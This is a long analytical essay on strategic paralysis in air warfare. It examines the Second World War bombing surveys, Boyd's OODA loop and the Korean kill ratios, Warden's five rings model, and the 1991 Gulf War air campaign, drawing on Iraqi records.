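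The Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein later argued that the Survey's own interviews with Japanese officials only weakly supported this conclusion. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa has argued that Soviet entry mattered more than the bombs. The bombs and Soviet entry came within a single week, so it is hard to say what each contributed, but the blockade and firebombing had gone on for months without producing a surrender.

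### Results and costs

The bombers eventually hit Germany's oil plants and railways hard enough to stop them working, so those campaigns pass the first two tests, but they only partly pass the third. The Allies wanted unconditional surrender, and got it after their armies had occupied most of Germany and Hitler was dead. The Survey believed that Germany would have had to stop fighting within a few months anyway, but the ground forces arrived too soon to test this. Harrison and Voth agree that the German economy eventually broke down, after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they expected.

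Japan's economy had also largely stopped, and the Allies obtained its surrender without an invasion. But its leadership was not paralysed. The government still had about two million troops and more than 9,000 aircraft in the home islands. It could still meet, reach a decision and order its forces to lay down their arms, which the Allies needed it to do.

Fadok's definition of paralysis requires sparing life, and neither campaign did so. The Survey estimated that bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and about 330,000 in Japan, and it counted some 158,000 British and American airmen lost over Europe. Later estimates for Germany reach about 350,000, although historians have lowered the Survey's figure for Hamburg from between 60,000 and 100,000 dead to about 40,000.

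Raids on cities caused much of this killing and generally did less to stop production than attacks on oil and railways. The oil and railway attacks were also imprecise. Only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. John Warden later claimed that guided weapons had overcome this lack of accuracy.

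## What does it mean to get inside an opponent's decision cycle?

John Boyd wanted to paralyse an enemy by making its leaders decide badly or too late, whereas the Allied bombers had tried to paralyse Germany by destroying what its factories and armies needed. Boyd flew F-86 Sabre fighters in the Korean War and later helped to shape the F-15 and F-16. After he retired in 1975, he read military history in the Pentagon library, working backwards from the Second World War to Sunzi, and turned what he found into a briefing called "Patterns of Conflict". It grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours, and he gave some 1,500 briefings in all.

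Boyd published almost nothing, so many people know his theory only from summaries. Frans Osinga, a former Dutch fighter pilot, traced Boyd's sources in his doctoral thesis, *Science, Strategy and War* (2005). Air University Press printed Boyd's slides in 2018 as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, and Brown and Osinga (2025) published transcripts of his talks in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*.

### Observe, orient, decide, act

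Boyd's OODA loop divides decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Suppose a colonel is defending a town. She observes by reading her scouts' reports and orients by working out what they mean, for example that a column on the northern road is the main attack. She decides to send her reserve north, and she acts when the reserve moves. The result becomes part of what she observes next, and the cycle begins again. Boyd thought of a decision as a hypothesis and an action as its test.

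The simple circle leaves out some of the feedback that Boyd included when he finally drew the loop in 1995. In his drawing, orientation also affects observation and action directly. A colonel who expects an attack from the north sends most of her scouts there and so learns little about the south. If her troops have trained together for years, they may react to an ambush without anyone stopping to decide.

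Orientation depends on people's inherited traits, culture and past experience as well as on new information. Boyd called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main focus of effort, because it shapes the other three steps. If the colonel is wrong about the northern road, deciding faster only sends her reserve to the wrong place sooner. Faster orders would not have helped the French much in May 1940 while they still expected the main attack in Belgium.

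Boyd wanted a commander to gain time relative to the enemy. Fadok describes this as tightening one's own decision loop or loosening the enemy's, and he counts accuracy as well as speed. An attacker can loosen the enemy's loop by jamming radios, staging false attacks or threatening several places at once. Boyd also wanted commanders to vary their actions, since an enemy can anticipate even a quick attacker who always does the same thing.

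### From mismatch to collapse

In Boyd's account, the enemy's trouble starts when what its leaders believe is happening doesn't match what they have to deal with. He borrowed two terms from Sunzi to describe how an attacker creates this mismatch. The *cheng* is the obvious move that holds the enemy's attention, and the *ch'i* is the unexpected move that does the damage. An attacker who keeps combining them in new ways makes the enemy's reports contradict one another.

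The leaders begin to doubt their information and wait for more, which delays their orders further. Units receive orders that don't fit their situation and stop trusting headquarters. Each then acts on its own idea of the battle, and the units no longer help one another. Boyd described this as a slide from uncertainty and doubt through confusion and disorder to fear, panic and chaos.

Boyd called the resulting fragments, which no longer work as one force, "non-cooperative centers of gravity". He criticised Clausewitz for telling commanders to strike where the enemy's mass is densest, and preferred to attack the connections that hold the enemy together. He did not expect everyone to give up once those connections broke. The attacker would still have to surround and destroy the isolated units, so the method could kill many people.

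Any of these steps can fail. A doubtful commander may turn cautious and keep his reserve safe, and frightened troops can recover, as the Germans did at Cambrai. Boyd illustrated the sequence with battles but did not measure how often one stage leads to the next. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* makes a more modest and more plausible claim, that uncertainty and doubt slow an opponent's orientation and worsen its decisions even if it never panics.

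### Six hours against twenty-four

Suppose an army called Blue completes a decision cycle in 6 hours and its opponent, Red, takes 24. At 6 a.m. on Monday, Red's scouts see Blue's tanks heading for a northern bridge, and Red's headquarters starts planning to block it. At noon Blue turns towards a southern bridge. It crosses at 6 p.m., captures a fuel depot at midnight and cuts the main road at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. At that moment Red's brigade takes up its position at the northern bridge, but Blue has made four moves since Red's scouts saw it heading there.

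Red's next order takes effect at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. Until then, the brigade is acting on Monday's picture, which is seven moves out of date by early Wednesday. Blue's orders are only six hours old when they take effect, and Red can move at most once in that time.

The number of moves by which a new order is out of date equals the slower side's cycle divided by the faster side's. If Red could plan and move in 12 hours, its orders would be two moves old instead of four. If Blue cut its cycle to 3 hours, they would be eight moves old. A side that let computers make its decisions might save more time, but the cycle also includes driving the tanks to the bridge, which would take as long as before.

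The calculation shows how old Red's orders are, but old orders only hurt Red if it should be doing something else. Suppose there is only one bridge and Red's brigade has dug in beside it. The order to hold the bridge is as good on Tuesday as it was on Monday, because Blue will still have to attack the bridge even if it changes its plan four times.

Red's commanders may also have standing orders. If the officer at the fuel depot has permission to burn the fuel when enemy tanks come within ten miles, he can do it in an hour, however slow his headquarters is. The British officer J. P. Storr raised a related objection to Boyd, that an army has no single loop because people at many levels make decisions at once. Brown and Osinga reply that Boyd knew this. "Patterns of Conflict" describes small units working through fast cycles within the slower rhythm of the headquarters above them. That answers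 Storr, but it also means Blue may have to outpace Red's captains as well as its generals. Armies that practise mission command rely on subordinates who know the aim to choose the method themselves.

Finally, Red may have no need to respond. If it has plenty of food and expects an allied army in two months, it can wait while Blue manoeuvres. Fighter pilots can also refuse to fight. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* and a companion article compare Boyd's loop with the method of Erich Hartmann, a German pilot credited with 352 victories in the Second World War. Hartmann looked for a target, decided whether he could surprise it, attacked and broke away. If the enemy had already seen him, he left and took what he called a coffee break, because he thought turning fights were dangerous and wasted time.

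### The Korean War kill ratio

Early in "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd gave three examples of what he meant: the German victory of 1940, an Israeli raid in 1976, and the F-86 Sabre's record against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea. The raid, a hostage rescue at Entebbe airport in Uganda, was a single surprise, so it doesn't show much about what happens when two sides go through many cycles. The Korean example seemed much stronger because Boyd had a number for it. In 1978 he told an audience that Sabres had shot down about 11 MiGs for each Sabre lost.

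This was puzzling because the MiG could climb and accelerate faster. Boyd knew that American pilots were generally better trained, but he did not think training could explain such a large margin. He pointed to the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let the pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch manoeuvres quickly. He concluded that Sabre pilots had completed their decision loops faster, leaving their opponents disoriented.

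Robinson had accepted the ratio in his own book, *The Blind Strategist*, and wrote the article to correct himself. The US Air Force's usual figure was 10 to 1. Later estimates are 8.2 to 1 by Kenneth Werrell, about 5.8 to 1 by Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, and between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1 by Thomas McKelvey Cleaver. Cleaver found that by 1952 the Americans were counting MiGs as destroyed even when a Sabre's gun-camera film did not show them going down. They also did not count a Sabre as a combat loss if it got home, even if it never flew again.

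Dildy and Thompson's figures also suggest that the opposing pilots mattered a lot. By their count, the Sabres had a kill ratio of only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, but about 9 to 1 against the other MiG units. The Sabre's better canopy should have helped against both. The comparison is imperfect because the elite divisions left in early 1952 and the early Sabres had less responsive controls than later models. But if the true margin was closer to Cleaver's figure, there is hardly any anomaly for Boyd's theory to explain.

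Some MiG losses had nothing to do with the pilots' decision cycles. At very high speed the aircraft could flip into a spin, and American pilots probably claimed some of the resulting crashes as kills. Sabres also waited above airfields to catch MiGs taking off and landing. The Russian historian Igor Seidov attributes nearly half the losses of two Soviet divisions between January and August 1952 to such attacks.

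Even if the Sabres really had shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre lost, that would not have shown that the MiG force was paralyzed. The MiGs' main task was to stop the bombers, and on most days their pilots chose not to fight the Sabres. They seldom flew far south of the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, so the Americans could claim control of the air over the battlefield. But the MiG force kept operating, and Cleaver thinks it stopped the Americans from bombing North Korea at will. China also used the war to train its pilots, and within four years turned a small force of trainees into a large jet air force.

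In the early 1980s Rodger Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, questioned whether the Korean data could support the theory. Boyd replied that the loop had come from work on two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17, and Brown and Osinga give a similar account. Boyd's calculations had predicted a close contest between the prototypes, but the YF-16 won easily, which he attributed to its quicker changes of manoeuvre. That is a fair answer about where the idea came from, but test flights can only show which aircraft is more agile. Boyd needed evidence that an opponent who falls behind will become confused and collapse.

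### What Boyd's defenders say

Robinson's attack in *The Blind Strategist* was much broader. He faulted Boyd's sources on the German victory of 1940 and blamed manoeuvre warfare, the doctrine Boyd helped bring into the US Marine Corps, for American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman, both retired Marine officers who favour manoeuvre warfare, call this critique "facile and hyperbolic". They concede that Boyd was not a professional historian and that his choice of cases was biased, but they value his ideas about uncertainty, adaptation and relative tempo. They are probably right that Robinson blames a doctrine for too much, since governments made many of the worst decisions in those two wars for reasons unrelated to tempo.

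Greenwood and Hoffman also want to change the loop before strategists use it. They argue that strategy depends more on understanding the right problem than on deciding quickly, and that it is the work of many people rather than one pilot. They replace observation with a more active search for information, and orientation with a process in which staffs frame the problem and test several answers. In their version, commanders also weigh risk explicitly and monitor whether the strategy is working.

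Brown and Osinga offer a stronger defence of Boyd. They say that most critics attack a simple circular diagram that Boyd never drew, and that he cared about variety, trust and learning as well as speed. He studied how armies had defeated blitzkrieg and guerrilla warfare, so he knew that neither method always worked. They accept that he chose historical examples to suit his argument, and that moving quickly through the decision cycle explains less at the level of national strategy, where a society has more ways to withstand an attack.

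Boyd's theory is more sensible but harder to test if it is about adapting better rather than acting faster. Evidence can refute the claim that the faster side wins, and the revised Korean figures count against it. The claim that the better-adapting side wins is much harder to refute, because historians tend to judge who adapted better by looking at who won. James Hasik, another critic, objects that Boyd also relied on analogies from physics and mathematics, which cannot show how armies behave.

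A better test would measure things that don't depend on the outcome, such as how old orders are when they reach the troops and whether neighbouring units still support one another. Gamelin's late orders in 1940 fit Boyd's account quite well on the first measure. Boyd offered no such measurements and gave planners no list of targets. Fadok contrasts Boyd's general way of thinking with the work of John Warden, who told air planners what to hit.

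## How does the five rings model choose what to attack?

John Warden devised the five rings in late 1988, when he was a planner on the Air Force staff in the Pentagon. He wanted a method that would work on any enemy and tell an air planner what to attack first. *The Enemy as a System* (Warden, 1995) compares good planning to the work of an architect, who starts with the town, works out what kinds of houses it needs and chooses the bricks last. A bricklayer who starts with the bricks cannot know how to lay out the streets. Warden thought Air Force training taught officers to think like bricklayers, starting with aircraft and weapons. He wanted them to start with the enemy as a whole and with what their own side hoped to get from it.

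### One pattern for every enemy

Warden argued that every organised enemy has the same basic parts, whether it is a state or a criminal gang. He drew them as five rings, with the most important in the middle, and explained them by comparing them to the human body.

| Ring | Human body | State | Drug cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain, eyes and nerves | Government, its communications and security | Leader, communications and security |
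| Organic (or system) essentials | Food, oxygen and the vital organs | Energy, food and money | Coca supply and processing |
| Infrastructure | Bones, blood vessels and muscles | Roads, airfields and factories | Roads, air routes and sea lanes |
| Population | Cells | People | Growers, processors and distributors |
| Fielded forces | White blood cells | Armed forces, police and firefighters | Street soldiers |

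Leadership comes first because only the leaders can make the concessions the attacker wants, and they make the complicated decisions that keep a country at war. The inner rings also contain fewer targets. Warden estimated that a state has one or two leaders, a few dozen essential facilities, many roads and bridges, and a very large population. The army has fewer members than the population, but governments build armies to survive attack. Warden therefore put the army last, and expected it to become "a useless appendage" once the rest of the state could no longer support it.

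Each ring has five rings of its own. An electricity grid, which belongs to a state's essentials, has a control centre, a supply of heat or water power, transmission lines, workers and repair crews. Fadok says a planner should keep dividing the rings until he finds the part that the rest of the ring depends on. The method also works on an army in the field. Its inner rings are the commander with his communications, then ammunition, fuel and food, then the roads and pipelines that carry them. A planner trying to stop an advancing army might attack its fuel before its tanks.

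### When the leaders are out of reach

Warden accepted that an attacker can seldom kill or capture a modern head of state. The attacker can still target the leader's communications, which makes the war harder to direct and may help rebels if the regime is unpopular. Beyond that, the planner works outwards through the other rings, aiming either to cause enough damage that the leaders decide to concede or to make resistance physically impossible. Warden used the term strategic paralysis only for the second aim. The two aims can conflict, since a government that has lost touch with its forces cannot order them to stop.

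Warden thought electricity was a particularly good target. He expected most states to make concessions if they lost their electricity, especially within days, unless the stakes were very high. Griffith's history of such attacks suggests otherwise. Transport is harder to disable because a country has many roads and bridges, and traffic can often take another route. Warden considered direct attacks on civilians immoral, and doubted that they would work against a police state, whose people may suffer a great deal before they turn on their government. He thought a campaign against the army was usually the longest and bloodiest option, though an attacker may have to fight the army to reach any other target.

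Warden also recognised an exception to his model. If an invader is so terrible that people see no hope in surrender, a whole population may rise up and fight with whatever it has. Each person then becomes a separate enemy, and attacking the centre achieves little. Warden thought people could defend themselves this way but could not mount an offensive.

### Serial and parallel attack

Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets, each with about ten points to aim at, so attacking 300 targets would take about 3,000 accurate hits. In what he called a serial attack, the attacker hits only one or two targets a day, so the enemy can strengthen the defences of the likely next target, send its repair crews to the last one and strike back. A parallel attack hits many targets at nearly the same time. Warden believed that hitting enough of them at once would make the damage "insuperable".

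David Deptula, an Air Force officer who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, took the terms from electrical circuits. *Effects-Based Operations* (Deptula, 2001) uses the example of Christmas lights. In a series circuit, the current must pass through each bulb to reach the next, whereas in a parallel circuit it reaches all of them at once. Earlier air campaigns worked like the series circuit, because bombers had to deal with radars, airfields and missile sites before they could reach a headquarters.

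Two inventions changed this, by Deptula's account. The first was the guided bomb. He reckoned that in 1943 it took 1,000 bomber flights and 9,000 bombs to hit one target, while in 1991 a single F-117 could hit two targets with two bombs. The second was stealth, which made the F-117 hard for radar to detect, so it needed few escorts. Early in the Gulf War, the Americans and their allies sent 41 non-stealth aircraft and drones to attack one target near Basra. Only eight carried bombs for it, and the others were there to jam or attack the defences and guard against fighters. At about the same time, 20 F-117s set out for 28 targets elsewhere.

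Deptula counted 152 separate targets in the plan for the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War, more than the US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from Britain, hit in all of 1942 and 1943. The comparison favors the 1991 plan a little, because it counts planned targets against targets actually hit and the Eighth Air Force was small for much of that time, but the difference is still very large. Deptula also pointed out that each of the main campaigns against German industry took five to seven months. While the bombers concentrated on one industry, the Germans could repair others.

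Germany's eventual collapse partly supports Warden, because by then the Allies were attacking oil and railways in the same months. But he and Deptula hoped to halt a whole country in a few days.

### Planning for effects

The planners of 1991 still had far more targets than stealth aircraft. Deptula responded with effects-based operations, in which planners decide how they want the enemy's behaviour to change and then look for the smallest attack that should cause that change. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO*, he recalls that his first attack plan had a column labelled "effects".

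Iraq directed its air defences from bunkers called sector operations centres. In August 1990, American intelligence knew of two, and weapons experts calculated that destroying each one would take eight F-117s. Only 16 were available, so attacking both would have used them all. By the end of the month, intelligence had found four centres, each with three to five smaller centres under it.

One of the planners then asked his colleagues to imagine a 2,000-pound bomb exploding at the other end of their own building. They might survive, but they would leave. The Iraqi bunkers only had to be out of use while ordinary aircraft flew past, so Deptula's group decided to send no more than two F-117 loads to any one centre. The planners used the aircraft this saved, along with others that became available, to attack more targets. Their final plan for the first day had F-117s making 76 attacks in 42 flights.

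The planners also judged results by whether the targeted system still worked. In mid-February 1991, an intelligence report concluded that the attacks on Iraq's electricity had not met their objective because some power stations had not suffered the required percentage of damage. Deptula objected that the electrical system was not working in Baghdad and was little better elsewhere. His group had already cut the attacks on power stations to "maintenance levels". Some Iraqi managers had shut down their own plants to avoid being bombed.

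Deptula asked whether the enemy's system had stopped working, which is a better question than the one the intelligence analysts were asking, whether the bombers had hit their targets. He was less careful about whether the attacker would get what it wanted. He wrote that an enemy who has lost control of its essential systems must give in or lose still more control, but a stubborn government may choose to lose more control. Planners who want to know which it will choose have to predict how people will behave, and US Joint Forces Command dropped the term "effects-based" in 2008 partly because it distrusted such predictions.

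### How many strikes it takes to keep a system down

Deptula's maintenance strikes were necessary because engineers repair bomb damage. Under steady attack, the number of nodes out of action settles at the number of strikes per day multiplied by the number of days each repair takes. Suppose a power network has 100 nodes, the attacker hits five working nodes a day, and engineers need eight days to repair each one. The number out of action rises by five a day until it reaches 40 on the eighth day, then stays there because the engineers restore five nodes a day, as many as the attacker hits. If the network keeps working until it has lost 60 nodes, the attacker can continue at this rate for a year without shutting the network down.

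Now suppose the attacker saves up its strikes and hits 60 nodes on the first day. The network stops at once, but all 60 nodes will be working again on the ninth day unless the attacker hits each one again before the engineers repair it. That takes 60 strikes every eight days, or 7.5 a day. If the attacker can still manage only five a day, 20 nodes will be working again on the ninth day and the network will restart.

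An attacker that can manage 7.5 strikes a day would reach 60 on the eighth day, so it doesn't need the big first blow to stop the network. Hitting everything at once stops it sooner, but only repeated strikes keep it stopped. Deptula's planners needed to stop the Iraqi bunkers only briefly, but a short stoppage may not be enough to make a government surrender.

Repair time matters as much as the number of strikes. If each repair took 12 days, five strikes a day would keep 60 nodes out of action. If the engineers learned to repair a node in four days, the attacker would need 15. Warden expected repairs to be slow because vital targets are expensive and have few backups, and because a parallel attack would leave the enemy with too many to mend at once. He may be right about large transformers, which manufacturers usually build to order. But German engineers quickly restarted even the vast oil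 plant at Leuna.

The calculation also treats every node as equally important. If the network would fail after losing the 30 nodes that carry the most power, the attacker could keep it down with fewer than four strikes a day. This is a good reason to divide the rings as Warden recommended, provided the planner can identify those nodes.

### Does the enemy get a turn?

The political scientist Eliot Cohen complained that analysts who think like this treat the enemy as "a passive collection of targets". He argued that they assume the enemy resembles them and so neglect its language, politics and culture. Fadok reports two replies. The five rings are meant to be a starting point, and a planner who keeps dividing them should discover what is distinctive about the society he is studying. Warden also claimed that a parallel attack would be over too quickly for the enemy to react. He thought action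 and reaction belonged to the age of slow campaigns and inaccurate weapons.

The first reply is reasonable, but the second claims too much. Repairing a power station is a reaction, and an attacker that wants the power to stay off has to deal with repairs every day. Deptula, who was more cautious than Warden, wrote that the enemy may respond in unexpected ways and that no intelligence service will ever know all the parts of the enemy's system. He thought mobile missile launchers, bad weather and slow damage reports had all lengthened the 1991 air campaign. His planners had also seen how incomplete their information was when the list of known Iraqi air-defence targets grew almost tenfold in the last days of August 1990.

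This is awkward for Warden, who held that an enemy's physical side is "in theory, perfectly knowable and predictable". He summed up his case for attacking it in an equation, physical strength times morale equals outcome. If physical strength falls close to zero, even the best morale cannot produce much.

Suppose an army starts with 100 points each for physical strength and morale, which multiply to give an outcome of 10,000. Bombing then cuts its physical strength to 20. The outcome is 2,000 if morale holds and 1,000 if morale falls by half, so morale still makes a big difference. It stops mattering only when physical strength reaches zero. Fadok points out that reducing physical strength to zero would amount to annihilation, which Warden thought rare, difficult and not very useful.

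### Is leadership always the best target?

Fadok doubts that the leaders are always the most important part of an enemy. They may decide one thing while the army or the people decide another. He thinks Warden would accept that an outer ring is sometimes the better target, but would still want planners to choose targets there for their effect on the leaders. This reply doesn't answer his objection, because it assumes that the leaders' decision settles the war.

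Warden relied heavily on analogies. He compared a state's leadership to the brain, without which the body is no longer a person, and to the sun, without which the planets would fly off into space. These analogies have the same weakness as Fuller's boxer, since a state whose president dies can usually find another.

Warden's historical examples are not much stronger. He noted that Germany went on resisting until Hitler died, but Hitler killed himself because Soviet troops had already reached the middle of Berlin. Warden also wrote that a few bombs around the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi in 1986 drove him to make concessions. The United States had wanted him to stop sponsoring terrorism, but a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the bombing that destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988.

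Warden's other example was William the Conqueror, who, by Warden's account, achieved his aim when an arrow killed King Harold at Hastings in 1066. But Harold died at the end of a long battle that also broke his army, and English nobles quickly chose another king. William had to march on London before they submitted, and he spent years putting down revolts.

### Is it a new theory?

Some critics have asked whether Warden simply restated the bombing theories of the 1920s and 1930s. The historian David Mets asks this in *The Air Campaign*, a study with the same title as Warden's first book. Cody, an Air Force major, compared American air planning in the 1940s with Instant Thunder, the plan Warden's staff drew up against Iraq in August 1990. He found the same ideas about strategic bombing, precision, and command and control in both.

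Fadok sees a change from attacking the enemy's economy to attacking its command. This fairly describes what American airmen emphasised, but the idea of attacking command was already old. Deptula mentions a British peer, Lord Montagu, who said in 1909 that aircraft could paralyse a nation by bombing its government buildings, telephone exchanges and railway stations. Deptula willingly placed himself in this tradition, arguing that the early theorists had the right idea but lacked the means, since their bombers were inaccurate and had to fight their way to the target.

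Better weapons make the targets much easier to hit, but that answers only part of the criticism, because the Allies hit Schweinfurt without stopping German industry. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that the five rings model also led the Air Force to neglect interdiction by encouraging the hope of one decisive blow. Interdiction is the slow work of cutting off an army's supplies and reinforcements, and it has helped to win wars.

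Warden cited the Gulf War as evidence for the five rings model. He had used the model to design Instant Thunder, and he said afterwards that "the facts validated the theory".

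## Was Iraq paralysed in 1991?

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and occupied it within days. The United States gathered a coalition in Saudi Arabia. From 17 January to 28 February 1991, the coalition bombed Iraq and its army in Kuwait, and it drove the Iraqis out. According to *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, a study by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, the main ground campaign took only the last 100 hours of the 43 days. Fadok noted that the victory made strategic paralysis fashionable.

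The fullest account of the bombing is the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993). The US Air Force commissioned the work, and Eliot Cohen, a critic of Warden's approach, directed it. His staff had no access to Iraqi records, so they could count strikes much better than they could measure confusion in Baghdad. Woods (2008), in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, supplied some of the missing evidence from Iraqi documents and tapes that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion.

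### From Instant Thunder to Desert Storm

Warden's staff started on Instant Thunder within days of the invasion. They chose the name to distinguish it from Rolling Thunder, the gradual bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s. The plan had 84 targets, and Warden expected the campaign to take six to nine days. Following his five rings, he put Iraq's leadership and communications first and left the Iraqi army in Kuwait almost alone.

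On 17 August Warden briefed General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the region, and three days later he briefed Schwarzkopf's air commander, Lieutenant General Charles Horner. Horner wanted to know what would stop Iraqi tanks from driving into Saudi Arabia while the bombers were over Baghdad. He didn't like Warden's answer and sent him back to Washington, but kept Deptula. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also insisted on attacking the Iraqi army, because he did not want Iraq to take its tanks home and use them again.

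Brigadier General Buster Glosson ran the new planning group in Riyadh, and Deptula planned the attacks on Iraq itself. They kept Warden's target categories, but Instant Thunder became the opening phase of a longer campaign, Desert Storm, in which the coalition would bomb the Iraqi army for weeks and then attack it on the ground.

The planners also dropped their early aim of decapitating Saddam Hussein's government, which Glosson's group had proposed in September 1990 in the hope that a new government would follow. The Gulf War Air Power Survey reports that Glosson briefed President Bush in October and came away understanding that Bush did not support an open attempt to kill Saddam. The planners also thought they would probably fail, because they believed he rarely slept in the same place for more than a few nights. They still bombed places where he might be. In the sixth week, F-111 bombers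 attacked bunkers and mobile command vehicles that the planners suspected he was using.

### Where the strikes went

The coalition made roughly 42,000 strikes. A strike is an attack by one aircraft on one target, so a single flight can count as several strikes. The figures below come from the Air Force's survey.

| Target | Strikes | Share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 260 | 0.6% |
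| Command and communications | 580 | 1.4% |
| Electricity | 280 | 0.7% |
| Iraqi ground forces | 23,430 | 56% |

Most of the other attacks were on airfields, air defences, missiles, weapons plants, bridges and oil. Desert Storm was therefore mainly an attack on fielded forces, the ring that Warden ranked last.

The count understates the effort against Baghdad. About 480 of the strikes on leadership and communications used guided weapons, while most aircraft attacking the army dropped unguided bombs, which were much more likely to miss. Stealthy F-117s flew most of these guided strikes, and cruise missiles hit many of the leadership targets in the first three days. The coalition passed the first test fairly well, though the American Joint Staff judged that some 45 leadership and communications targets were still working just before the ground attack.

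### Electricity and telephones

The planners had several reasons for attacking Iraq's power supply. They expected the attacks to force command posts and air defences to run on back-up generators, and to cause power surges that would damage computerised telephone exchanges. They believed that making and storing chemical and biological weapons took a lot of electricity. Glosson also thought that turning off the lights in Baghdad would show Iraqis that Saddam could not protect them.

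Baghdad lost its public electricity on the first night and did not get it back during the war. At one power station in the south of the city, the attackers scattered conductive threads that short-circuited the switchyard and forced the plant to shut down. By the end of the war, about 88 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity was out of use.

Conducting threads did little damage that a camera could record. Analysts could see from satellite pictures that Iraq was dark, but they could not be sure why or how long it would stay dark. The Gulf War Air Power Survey suggests that this uncertainty partly explains why aircraft also attacked many power stations with high explosives. The planners had asked crews to aim at transformers and switchyards, which engineers could repair sooner, but crews hit the generator halls at many stations, causing more lasting damage than the plan required.

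The telephone network was harder to stop. Western firms had built much of it, so the planners knew that the main exchange in Baghdad, Al Karakh, had its switching equipment on the top two floors, and F-117s hit those floors. But coaxial cables, microwave relays and fibre-optic lines ran side by side south towards Kuwait, so the Iraqis could use another if one failed. By the end of the second week the planners could see that the network had not collapsed. They kept looking for more links to cut, and their list of communications targets grew from 56 to nearly 150. F-117s brought down spans of two bridges in Baghdad because the planners thought they carried cables. Officials in Washington apparently decided that bombing the city's other bridges would not be worth the bad publicity.

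The Americans also had a reason to leave some communication links alone, since they could learn by listening to them. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that Saddam's government was "neither paralyzed nor broken" when the ground offensive began. Its staff assumed that nearly 850 strikes must have caused serious disruption, but they could not estimate how much.

### What Saddam could still do

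The captured records show that Iraq's government kept working, though slowly and often badly. At about three in the morning on 17 January, an hour or so after the first American helicopters crossed the border, the army's deputy chief of staff called the commander of III Corps in Kuwait to say that bombs had hit the air force's headquarters in Baghdad. Within another hour and a half, two divisions in Kuwait had received coded orders to start sabotaging oil fields under an existing plan.

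A courier carried Saddam's handwritten order to fire missiles at Israel. It reached the commander of the missile force, General al-Ayyubi, at eleven that morning. Al-Ayyubi had already told his crews to fuel the missiles, because he had standing orders to strike Israel if war began. They fired eight early the next day. Iraq went on launching Scuds until 25 February, when one killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

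On 19 January Saddam decided that his forces could not compete with American electronics and should stop making calls the enemy could intercept. Important messages were to go by personal letter. He did not lift the ban on wireless communication until 2 March. The coalition had hoped that cutting cables would push the Iraqis onto radios, which the Americans could intercept, but Iraqi commanders mostly avoided using them.

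Couriers are slow, but Saddam did not need to send many orders. He wanted his troops to stay in their trenches, survive the bombing and then inflict heavy losses in a long ground war. A small part of the prewar network was enough to direct an army that was mostly staying in place. But Woods points out that, because of the silence, the first reports of the helicopters almost certainly never reached Baghdad.

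He also adapted within days. On the first morning he told the air force to move its MiG-29s to airfields that the coalition had already hit, because he expected it to attack undamaged ones next. On 21 January he ordered air-defence crews to save ammunition, because he thought the enemy was trying to shorten a war that he meant to prolong. The coalition had not prevented him from giving this order, which did his army some harm. Soldiers who could see and hear aircraft but were not allowed to fire felt defeated. Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said after the war that coalition pilots had bombed more accurately because nobody was shooting at them.

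Iraq's largest operation of the war began on 29 January, when troops from several divisions attacked into Saudi Arabia and occupied the evacuated town of Khafji. The Iraqi command hoped to start a ground battle at close quarters, where the Americans could make less use of their aircraft. Saudi and Qatari troops retook the town within two days with American support, and aircraft broke up the Iraqi units moving up behind. The Iraqi command could still plan and launch an attack by several divisions, but it could not support one under enemy air attack. The Iraqi military nevertheless treated Khafji as a victory and taught it at the war college.

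### The Al Firdos bunker

On 13 February two F-117s each dropped a bomb on the Al Firdos bunker in a Baghdad suburb. It was one of ten reserve shelters for officials, and planners had left all ten alone until intelligence reports early in the month suggested this one was being used as a command post. According to Iraqi officials, families were sleeping on the upper floor. The officials first reported 200 to 300 civilian deaths, and later counts passed 400.

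Television crews filmed the bodies of civilians killed when two bombs hit a bunker in Baghdad. The same day, Schwarzkopf told Glosson to show him every target in central Baghdad before anyone attacked it. Strikes on leadership targets fell sharply for a week, and the planners returned to these targets only in the last days of the war. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found that the planners had no sign of civilians in the bunker, and it judged the restrictions mild compared with those of the Vietnam War. But the effort against Iraq's leadership was already small, and the bunker strike interrupted it. An attacker that cares about opinion at home has less freedom to attack a capital than Warden's theory assumes.

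Woods suggests in a footnote that the bunker may partly have been a trap. He points to Saddam's order of 19 January, which told units not to transmit from any building worth more than the radio. That is thin evidence, since a sensible commander would also give this order to protect his buildings.

### The army in Kuwait

Bombing disrupted the Iraqi army in Kuwait far more than it disrupted the government in Baghdad. Aircraft destroyed bridges and lorries on the roads south, so food that had reached the corps and divisions often got no further. In late January the commander of one front-line infantry division ordered his men to round up local camels and find soldiers who knew how to graze them, because he expected that camels would not attract jets.

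From 5 February, F-111s also used small laser-guided bombs against individual tanks at night, which few people had thought possible. The aircrews believed that most of these bombs destroyed a vehicle. When analysts examined the craters around three Republican Guard divisions, they could match only 35 to 45 per cent of the craters to a wrecked or immobilised vehicle. That rate was still impressive, and the attacks also led Iraqi tank crews to avoid their own tanks.

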